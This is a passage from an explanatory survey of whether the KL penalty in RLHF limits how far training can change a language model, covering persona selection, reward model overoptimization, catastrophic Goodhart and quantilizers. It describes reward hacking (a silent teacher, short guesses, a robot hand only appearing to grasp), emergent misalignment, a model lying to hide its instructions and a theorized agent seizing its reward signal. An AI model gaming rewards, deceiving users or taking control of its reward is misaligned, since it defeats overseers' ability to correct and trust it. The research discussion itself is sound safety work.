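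Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, dispute that the cap provides safety. They consider an agent that developers penalize for diverging from a Bayesian model of what a trusted person would do, and argue that the KL constraint no longer reliably controls such an agent once it is sufficiently advanced. A Bayesian predictor that has seen limited data can't rule out much, so it assigns some probability to actions the trusted person would never take, and training on a reward can make those actions more likely. They concede that existing systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and report signs that the theory could matter in practice. If they are right, the penalty may prevent training from adding new good dispositions without reliably preventing bad ones.

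### Late training as a thin layer

Other writers infer from the idea of selection that alignment training will have shallow effects, or at least that the work should start earlier. The fullest recent statement is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is, so they predict the effect of rewarding an answer by asking what sort of character would have given it.

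Two examples illustrate the argument from ambiguity. In the first, a model can keep its instructions secret by falsely claiming not to know them or by saying that it can't share them. A reward for secrecy alone scores these equally, but Marks and colleagues expect the false claim to strengthen a character who is willing to lie. Their second example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code begins to express a wish to harm people. When the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same code is no longer evidence of malice, and the wider change does not appear.

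Studies of networks' internals also give some support. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that traced emergent misalignment largely to one internal feature, which is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another study found that the direction in a network's activations that marks the Assistant character exists before post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find features that date from pretraining easier to interpret, which would make the evidence look more favorable than it is.

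If pretraining supplies the characters a model can play, developers should try to improve those characters. Marks and colleagues therefore favor adding stories of admirable AI systems to the training data, and cite an experiment in which more descriptions of good AI behavior in pretraining led to better behavior after post-training. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter public statement, goes further than the technical post by describing human-like behavior as the default and saying the company would not know how to train an assistant without it.

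None of this shows that the KL penalty causes persona selection. The insecure-code results came from supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples, with no such penalty in the objective, and the model still seems to have drawn on an existing character. Persona selection may therefore result from how pretrained networks generalize, in which case it would happen without the penalty too. This supports the broader claim that training selects among existing personas, but weakens the narrower claim that it does so because of the penalty.

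The forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* raises the further worry that alignment techniques might shape the selected character but not whatever else drives the model's behavior. The post offers analysis but no experiments. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the character explains. The version on the forum LessWrong, *The persona selection model*, adds the question of whether models will stay persona-like as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

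### How much survives when beta is small

An obvious objection is that the cap's size depends entirely on numbers that developers choose. If rewards span a range of R rather than 1, the cap becomes exp(R/β), and if rewards have no bound, there is no cap. In one of the two larger experiments by Zhao and colleagues, which used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, rewards ran from about −10 to 10 and β was 2. The odds could therefore change by a factor of at most about 22,000, the same cap as with rewards from 0 to 1 and a β of 0.1. In the other, which used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, rewards ran from about −7 to 7 and β was 0.2, which raises the cap to about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Zhao and colleagues describe both values of β as relatively high.

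A cap of that size excludes very little. At a β of 0.01 and rewards from 0 to 1, a behavior needs a reference probability of only 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A specific 50-token passage meets that threshold if each token has a probability of 14 percent under the reference, so the optimal model could recite it in answer to most prompts. The earlier example of 20 independent choices, which was out of reach at a β of 0.05, is easily within reach at 0.01.

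Defenders of the cap can answer that developers aren't free to make β as small as they like, because the penalty also has to prevent overoptimization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats this constraint as part of practical RLHF. But the limit then depends on the quality of the reward model, and a better reward model would let developers loosen it. Some researchers already treat the limit as a defect to work around. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) proposes a target that moves with the model during training, so that the model can explore beyond what the original reference supports.

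The argument from ambiguity is stronger, because if two dispositions earn exactly the same reward, training preserves their prior odds at any β. If the rewards differ even slightly, the outcome depends on β. To overturn prior odds of 1,000 to 1, the reward must favor the less likely disposition by 6.9 times β, which is 0.69 at a β of 0.1 but only 0.069 at a β of 0.01. In the two-answer example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of the preferred answer from 14 percent to 87 percent. With a weak penalty, a slight and possibly accidental preference in the reward model can outweigh the reference model's prior odds. If raters even slightly prefer the flattery of an AI that only pretends to be helpful, that preference could determine which character training selects.

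## The case that the penalty is only an optimization tool

If a reward model has slight, accidental preferences, developers can limit their effect by keeping the tuned model near the reference, or they can improve the reward model. Researchers who treat the KL penalty as an optimization tool see a better reward model as the long-term solution. They consider staying close to the reference useful while rewards are unreliable and training is unstable, but not valuable in itself.

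### Wanting the best answer

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, made this objection in an online discussion of the Bayesian argument. Korbak, Perez and Buckley consider it a defect that training on reward alone can produce a model that always gives the same answer. Christiano thinks developers should often want such a model. If one answer looks best given everything the model has learned, he sees no reason for it to pick another at random.

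Christiano argues that even when a system needs varied answers, the reward can produce them without a penalty. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at a problem. Ten identical attempts are no better than one, so each attempt earns a reward for solving the problem given that all the earlier attempts failed. An answer then loses value as it becomes more like the earlier ones, and a model that maximizes this reward will vary its answers. Christiano doubts that staying close to the distribution of web text is a good way to get ten useful answers, and says it "feels like more of a hack to me" than working out what one wants and optimizing for that.

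Christiano still sees two uses for the penalty. It keeps the model trying different answers, so that training can find better ones, and it slows the model's change enough for the reward model to keep up. He adds, more speculatively, that a human overseer may also need time to keep up. Both uses concern training, and neither is a reason to want the finished model to resemble the reference.

Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, argued that even these uses don't require a penalty toward the reference. As long as training changes the model only a little, he expected any method to work if it raises reward and controls how far the model moves. PPO has its own control, which compares each sampled token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the recent version that sampled it, and removes the incentive for further change once the two differ by more than a set margin, often 20 percent.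 This limits each update, but many updates can still take the model far from the reference. Hilton said developers can remove the KL penalty from the reward entirely if they tune PPO appropriately.

Korbak agreed that this was plausible, but replied that early stopping and PPO's clipping are implicit KL penalties, so the resulting model can still be seen as an updated prior. An idealized calculation supports him. Suppose each training step finds the exact model that maximizes reward minus λ times KL(new || previous). Each step then multiplies the previous model's probabilities by exp(r/λ) and renormalizes. After T steps, starting from the reference ρ,

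π_T(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(T · r(y) / λ)

This is the tilted distribution with β = λ/T. Ten steps with λ = 1 produce the same model as a penalty toward the original reference with β = 0.1, even though the original reference no longer appears in the objective after the first step. PPO follows this path only roughly, because it uses noisy samples and its implicit penalty reverses the arguments of the KL divergence.

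Hilton and Korbak can therefore both be right. In the idealized case, a model trained without the penalty is still a reweighting of the reference, but the strength of the reweighting depends on how long training lasts. With rewards from 0 to 1, T steps of training can change the odds by a factor of at most exp(T/λ), so without the penalty the change is capped only if developers stop training.

### An experiment with a known true reward

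The main evidence for the tool view comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) aimed to measure how far training can go before overoptimization begins. The result is an early one from GPT-3 models, and it isn't independent of Hilton's objection because he co-wrote the paper.

Collecting enough human labels to measure this would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a synthetic design. They replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its score as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They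 then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimized with both PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and best-of-n sampling. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of PPO runs. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They computed its divergence with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

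With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the divergence grew, while the proxy score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to the square root of the divergence. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues used its square root, d = √KL(tuned || initial). For each method, they fitted a curve in d to the gold score, measured relative to the starting model's average. In the table, their two fitted constants are labeled a and b to avoid confusion with the penalty coefficient β, and their values differ between the two methods. The table's last three rows follow from the formulas by calculus.

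| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a / 2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / 4b | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

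### What moves the peak

For reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly constant as the proxy reward model grew, while b fell smoothly. A larger reward model therefore moves the peak to a greater divergence and a higher gold score. Under the formula, even a small drop in b moves the peak a long way. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats with a gold score of 1.4. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the score to 1.8.

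More comparison data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, but a single pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

The size of the model being tuned mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the smaller model and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The comparison covered only two sizes, but the result is what we would expect if the penalty were only an optimization tool, since it suggests that the safe distance depends mainly on the reward model and not on the model being tuned.

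Gao and colleagues argue that noise can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, optimizing the proxy selects partly for noise. When the noise varies as much as the gold score does, only half of each gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. Under simple assumptions about the noise, however, the gold score would never fall. They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep favoring length after it stops helping. On this account, larger reward models have a smaller b because they are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

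### The penalty and early stopping

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of runs, the gold score at a given divergence stayed the same. A larger penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which developers could also have reached by stopping sooner. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues therefore left it out of their other experiments. They could not explain why PPO's own step limit seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they warned that the penalty result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

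This is good evidence that the penalty is replaceable, but it does not show that distance from the reference is unimportant. Every curve in the experiment has a peak, and a run without a penalty will go past it unless somebody stops training. The result also concerns only average scores. Two models with the same divergence and gold score can still differ in the variety of their answers, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley wanted the penalty to protect.

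The experiment also doesn't establish how many nats of divergence are safe. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n searches close to the original model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas in unpenalized reinforcement learning the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

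### Later work on the same curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that fit the language model directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization doesn't seem to be unique to PPO. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not stop win rates from declining, and may have made the decline worse. Because GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, this is a weaker test than one in which the true score is known.

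A more recent theoretical result helps explain why distance matters. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider a reward model that learned from one distribution of answers and now scores answers from another. They prove that

error in the tuned model's average reward ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution)

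where C = √(1 + χ²) and χ² is another measure of how far the tuned model's answers have moved from that distribution. If the training answers came from the reference model and the prompts are the same, C is 1 when the tuned model equals the reference and at least exp(KL/2) otherwise, with KL measured from the reference.

Suppose the earlier one-in-ten-thousand behavior is worthless, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1 and scores everything else correctly. The root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers is only 0.01, so the reward model looks very accurate. With β at 0.1, training again raises the behavior's frequency to 69 percent, and C is 69. The average error on the trained model's answers is then 0.69, the largest the bound allows.

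This agrees with Gao and colleagues that a more accurate reward model permits a longer journey, but it adds a condition. The reward model must be accurate on the answers that the tuned model will end up giving, and high accuracy on the reference model's answers is no guarantee of that. (Rewards with extreme errors are a harder case still, because a model can exploit them at very little divergence.)

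Tang and colleagues also analyze the common practice of clipping the log ratio at some threshold τ, which developers do because a few rare answers can have enormous log ratios and destabilize training. The penalty on a single answer then can't exceed β times τ, however unlikely the reference model was to give it. Clipping makes sense if the aim is stable training, but it is harder to reconcile with the aim of reaching an exact posterior, because the tilted distribution is the optimum only of the unclipped objective.

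### Going further with a better reward

If the penalty is only an optimization tool, the quality of the reward sets the practical limit on preference training, and developers can loosen the exp(1/β) cap as their rewards improve. The claim that preference training can only select among existing dispositions would then reflect the reward models of a particular period rather than a permanent limit of the method.

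One way to improve the reward is to collect new comparisons during training, on answers from the current model, and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies for this. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the gold score becomes

d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

The peak then moves out to k times the original distance, or k² times the divergence, and the gain there is k times as large. Two rounds would permit four times the divergence and twice the improvement. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must also break down when the rounds become very short, since otherwise developers could gain without limit by refreshing the reward model often enough. Gao and colleagues left the experiment to future work, so the exact multiples deserve little trust.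 The direction of the effect is more plausible, and it fits Christiano's argument that the model should be slowed down so that the reward model can keep up.

### If the reward never becomes good enough

One reply to Christiano in the same discussion was that his approach depends on feedback eventually becoming good even for tasks as difficult as telling the truth. If it never does, staying close to existing text remains an important protection against optimizing bad feedback. Korbak made the related argument that web text might already be roughly aligned with human preferences, so preference training would only have to adjust it, and the reward model would only have to score text that resembles it. He added that a good Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly.

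The experiment by Gao and colleagues can't settle this dispute, because its gold score is correct by definition. They point out that in real training, the labels people give can also differ from what those people actually want. Their example is a robotic hand trained from human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Honesty is especially vulnerable to this kind of error. If labelers cannot tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth, more comparisons and a larger reward model will only reproduce their mistake more accurately.

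Early stopping also becomes much harder to use. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they could measure it. When the labelers themselves are wrong, human ratings can keep rising while honesty declines, so developers would have to choose a cautious distance without knowing where the peak is. On the tool view, a better reward would justify moving the model further from its starting point. For honesty and intent, that depends on finding better ways to judge answers, which neither more data nor larger reward models will supply.

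But this reply only gives developers a reason to keep using the tool, perhaps indefinitely. It doesn't give closeness to the reference any value in itself. The protection also depends on the quality of the reference. Web text contains many confident falsehoods, and a model that stays close to it may keep repeating them. Korbak suggested that web text may already be roughly aligned, but gave no evidence for this.

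Closeness to the pretrained distribution matters for its own sake only if developers want a predictor, in which case any departure from the conditioned distribution is a mistake. *Conditioning Predictive Models* takes this position when it lists reinforcement learning with a KL penalty alongside prompting as a way to obtain a conditional of the pretrained distribution. Korbak thought much of his disagreement with Christiano came from this choice of goal. Someone who wants a store of knowledge that can answer questions may value closeness to human text in itself, while someone who wants a decision-maker may value it only as a means. When another participant asked about models that query search engines or hold conversations during training, Korbak conceded that one arguably wants those models to settle on the single best action in each situation.

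## The case that a small KL divergence permits large changes in behavior

People who believe in the cap and people who regard the penalty as a tool both tend to read KL divergence as a measure of how much a model has changed. Critics of that reading think a small divergence is weak evidence of a small change, partly because KL divergence is an average of log ratios, which can be modest even when particular behaviors change drastically.

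### The price of changing one behavior

Take any yes-or-no property of an answer, such as whether it flatters the user. If the reference model's answers have the property with probability p and the tuned model's with probability q, then

KL(tuned || reference) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The right-hand side is the KL divergence after sorting all answers into two groups and ignoring differences within each group. Ignoring differences can't increase a KL divergence, so the full divergence is at least this large. The two divergences are equal when the tuned model keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the answers within each group.

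Making the earlier one-in-10,000 behavior certain requires a KL divergence of 9.2 nats. Raising its probability to 50% requires 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.0001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9999), which is 4.26 − 0.35, or 3.9 nats. The table gives the minimum KL divergence in nats for other cases.

| Probability under the reference | Raised to 1 in 100 | Raised to one half | Raised to certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
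| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 9.7 | 20.7 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.40 | 22.3 | 46.1 |

Producing a strange behavior occasionally takes far less KL divergence than producing it habitually. Nobody would ever see an event of probability 10⁻²⁰ in samples from the reference, yet 0.4 nats is enough to put it in one answer out of a hundred. A limit on KL therefore restricts how often a strange behavior can occur much more than whether it occurs at all. Whether training leads to such a change depends on the reward. If the behavior receives a reward of 1 and everything else receives 0, this particular change improves the KL-regularized objective only when β is below about 0.025.

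A model can drop even a common behavior with only a small KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model refuses 40 percent of requests, training can eliminate refusals, a change users would certainly notice, with a KL divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats.

### Bounds that cover every behavior at once

The event bound requires knowing how often the reference shows the behavior. A more general guarantee uses total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between two models' probabilities for any event. Pinsker's inequality relates it to KL:

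TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Pinsker's inequality limits how much the frequency of any behavior can change at a given KL divergence. The limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, 50 points at 0.5 nats, and 100 points at 2 nats. No frequency can change by more than 100 points anyway, so the inequality gives no constraint at 2 nats or more.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still holds above 2 nats:

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

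Its proof uses the overlap between the two models, B = Σ_y √(π(y)ρ(y)). Total variation distance is at most √(1 − B²). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so B ≥ exp(−KL/2). The inequality follows from these two bounds.

This bound never reaches 1, but it soon stops being useful as the divergence grows. It allows a change of 93 percentage points at 2 nats, 99.7 at 5 nats and 99.998 at 10 nats. The event bound shows that such changes are possible. At 2 nats, a trained model can always do something that the reference model does 13.5 percent of the time, and at 10 nats it can always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 answers.

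### What an average hides

Suppose training leaves the model unchanged on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and moves it by 20 nats on the last one. The average divergence is then 0.02 nats, and Pinsker's inequality implies that no behavior's overall frequency has changed by more than 10 percentage points. But on the one affected prompt, 20 nats is enough to take a behavior from once in 485 million answers under the reference model to every answer. If that is the only prompt where lying would benefit the model, the average leaves out most of what matters about its honesty.

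This is a bigger problem for interpreting reported KL figures than for defending the cap. The penalized objective is a sum over prompts, so an ideal optimizer weighs reward against divergence separately on each prompt, and the exp(1/β) cap holds for every one. With rewards from 0 to 1, a divergence of 20 nats on a single prompt can improve the objective only if β is below 0.05.

Averaging KL divergence over tokens can also hide a large change in behavior. Suppose the reference model would start on a certain plan 1 percent of the time. A tuned model that always starts on it has a divergence of 4.6 nats, mostly from the tokens where the answers first differ. The text that follows may add nothing, because the reference would continue the plan in the same way once it had begun. Averaged over a 500-token answer, the total is less than 0.01 nats per token.

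A commenter on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. If so, it would keep the English natural but do little to restrain long-term plans, and a model could exploit its reward in fluent, well-argued paragraphs. The commenter offers no data, only an intuition, but this behavior is mathematically possible with a small KL divergence.

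### Rewards with extreme errors

A very small divergence can also defeat the purpose of training if the reward model sometimes makes enormous mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and studies the case where the error is heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of the error exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−ax) for every positive a, as it does for a power law but not for a normal distribution.

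Their construction starts with a high reward threshold t, which answers from the reference model exceed with probability p. It raises that probability to c/t, where c is a constant, by multiplying the probabilities of all answers above the threshold by one factor and those of all other answers by another. Answers above the threshold have rewards greater than t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

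If the tuned model raises the chance of a reward above t to slightly more than c/t, the average reward grows without limit as t grows. For example, the reward might exceed t with probability 1/t³ under the reference (for t of at least 1), and the tuned model might raise this to 1/√t.

| Threshold | Chance under the reference | Chance under the tuned model | Rise in average reward | Divergence (nats) |
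|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

The construction fails if the tail is exponential, because ln(1/p) then grows in proportion to t. Raising the average reward by about c therefore requires a KL divergence of about c nats, or a fixed multiple of that, whatever the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference model's level as the divergence goes to zero. Nearly all the extra reward is therefore error rather than utility. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Bayesian reading also fails in this case, because the sum Z is infinite at every β and so there is no tilted distribution for the tuned model to approach.

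These proofs show that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which would leave room for utility to grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. In Kwa and colleagues' toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme each exploit is. Once the average reward is large, the AI does best by making the exploits more extreme and letting quality decline to stay within the KL limit.

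Their result for light-tailed errors is much more encouraging. If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without bound as β falls toward zero. Heavy and light tails differ in a similar way when a system keeps only answers that score above a threshold, so the weakness under heavy tails isn't specific to KL.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random sequences were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and two models are a small sample.

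Light tails would not guarantee good outcomes either, because the encouraging theorem also assumes that error and utility are independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but adds normally distributed noise to the scores of ordinary ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary answers with lucky noise, so selecting for ever-higher scores does not raise quality above ordinary. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why the gold score declined in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

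Developers can avoid catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the reward, as Kwa and colleagues agree. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the average reward cannot change by more than the total variation distance. A divergence of 0.02 nats can therefore raise it by at most 0.1, and infinite reward at vanishing divergence is impossible. But bounds can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose true gains and losses are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its reward, the agent receives the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping point, however large the loss is.

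Bounded rewards can also be gamed. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of simple rewards, such as one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. The models often learned to write a short guess, because a short answer is easier to produce than a correct one. Qwen3-4B solved 22 percent of problems in at least one of four attempts when trained on the sum, and 58 percent when trained with a rule that rewarded brevity only in correct answers. The theoretical analysis leaves out the KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much a penalty would help.

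### A reference that can't rule things out

Cohen and colleagues dispute that a cap on KL divergence provides safety. They argue that a model can stay close to an imitation of a trusted person without staying close to the person.

Their simplest reason is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Distances on a map do, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third can't be more than two miles apart. But two small KL divergences don't guarantee that a third is small. Suppose an imitator takes an action 1 percent of the time that a trusted person never takes, and otherwise matches the person. KL(person || imitator) is only 0.01 nats. If the tuned model copies the imitator exactly, KL(tuned || imitator) is zero, but KL(tuned || person) is infinite because the tuned model sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

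Imitation training reduces KL(person || imitator), which averages over the things the person does, so it only weakly penalizes the imitator for giving probability to things the person doesn't do. If the imitator gives one of these actions a probability of 1 percent, a policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

Their main theorem extends this to an ideal Bayesian imitator, however long it has observed the trusted person. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every possible program and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length.

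For any program that predicts the person's actions, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to earning as much reward as possible. Both programs fit all the data so far equally well, so their relative weights have not changed. If the variant is n bits longer, it has 2⁻ⁿ times the original's weight. Because this holds for every program in the mixture, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. An agent that makes the switch therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most n × ln 2 nats, or 0.69 nats per bit, over the rest of its life.

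The length n covers the code for a planner, a description of the reward, a description of the event and one technical quantity. It doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. The event can be as trivial as reaching a particular time step. An agent can imitate the reference exactly until the event occurs, using none of its KL budget, and then use the whole budget.

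The theorem shows that a policy with almost maximal reward has limited divergence from the imitator. The conclusion that this is dangerous also requires assuming that almost maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues are considering an agent that could secure its reward permanently only by taking control of the reward signal away from people.

There are reasons for caution about applying this to real systems. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, and no computer can run it exactly. The bound also depends on n. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. That is little for an agent that produces millions of tokens in its lifetime, but far more than the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in their experiment.

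### The silent teacher

In that experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write the teacher's lines in conversations between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the agent's reference model. Another model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward.

A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty kept it from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues instead designed the agent so that its total divergence over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a set budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

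With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing so that more replies would fit. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little divergence because Mixtral tends to continue patterns in the preceding text. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to make silence certain or change the spacing, but its behavior still shifted somewhat in the same direction.

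When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained base model's over the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time. It chose the 10-nat agent's over the 20-nat agent's 82 percent of the time.

A KL divergence of ten nats could make a behavior certain only if the reference already showed it in at least about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even this small share of real teachers answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence, so they infer that the agent was further from real conversations than from Mixtral. This is a plausible guess, but they did not measure how often such silences occur in the training data.

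They also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total budget, which halved the divergence available per token. The agent was silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, because it had longer to benefit after using part of the budget to switch to silence. They conclude that developers should monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

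The experiment clearly shows that a small KL divergence can permit a large change in behavior, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated this change as one for the worse. It supports the theorem less strongly, because Cohen and colleagues say they haven't confirmed that the highest-reward policies are generally simple, which the theory requires. Mixtral could also already produce silence, so defenders of the KL limit could fairly describe the result as selection among existing behaviors.

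### Making the reference more cautious

Cohen and colleagues argue that limiting total variation distance instead of KL would be worse, even if the reference were the trusted person. With a limit of 0.1, for example, a model could do anything a tenth of the time. A limit on KL at least ensures that whatever is impossible under the reference stays impossible.

They would change the reference instead. Their imitator would keep a set of plausible models of the person and give each action the lowest probability assigned by any of them. Suppose three models give an action probabilities of 5 percent, 1 percent and zero. Averaging them equally gives the action a probability of 2 percent, so an agent can take it with certainty with a KL divergence of 3.9 nats. The cautious imitator gives the action a probability of zero, so no finite limit on KL divergence allows the agent to take it.

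If the set includes the correct model of the person, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the person. An ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee this, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The cautious imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system stops and asks a person for help.

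Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator. An exact version is computationally intractable, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend substituting a handful of networks when a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that keeping a system close to human behavior could limit what it achieves. In an online discussion of their paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another thought that rewards extend to new situations better than behavior does, since people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps.

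Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to make an agent cautious through its rewards. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their Bayesian agent treats a very large negative reward as possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has much to lose and little to gain from novel schemes, so it avoids them.

### Capping the ratio instead of the average

Limiting how much more likely any single action can become also gives a stronger guarantee. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method that does this, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a person might do, ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent.

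No action can be more than ten times as likely under a 0.1-quantilizer as under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most ten times the trusted distribution's, for any kind of harm that is never negative, including kinds nobody thought to measure. If one in a million actions from the trusted distribution would cause a particular disaster, at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's actions would.

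A 0.1-quantilizer's divergence from the trusted distribution is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A general limit of 2.3 nats is much weaker, because by the event bound it would allow the one-in-a-million disaster to happen 20 percent of the time. The quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, while the general limit applies only to the average over actions, so a model can stay close to the trusted distribution on ordinary actions and still make a terrible one far more likely.

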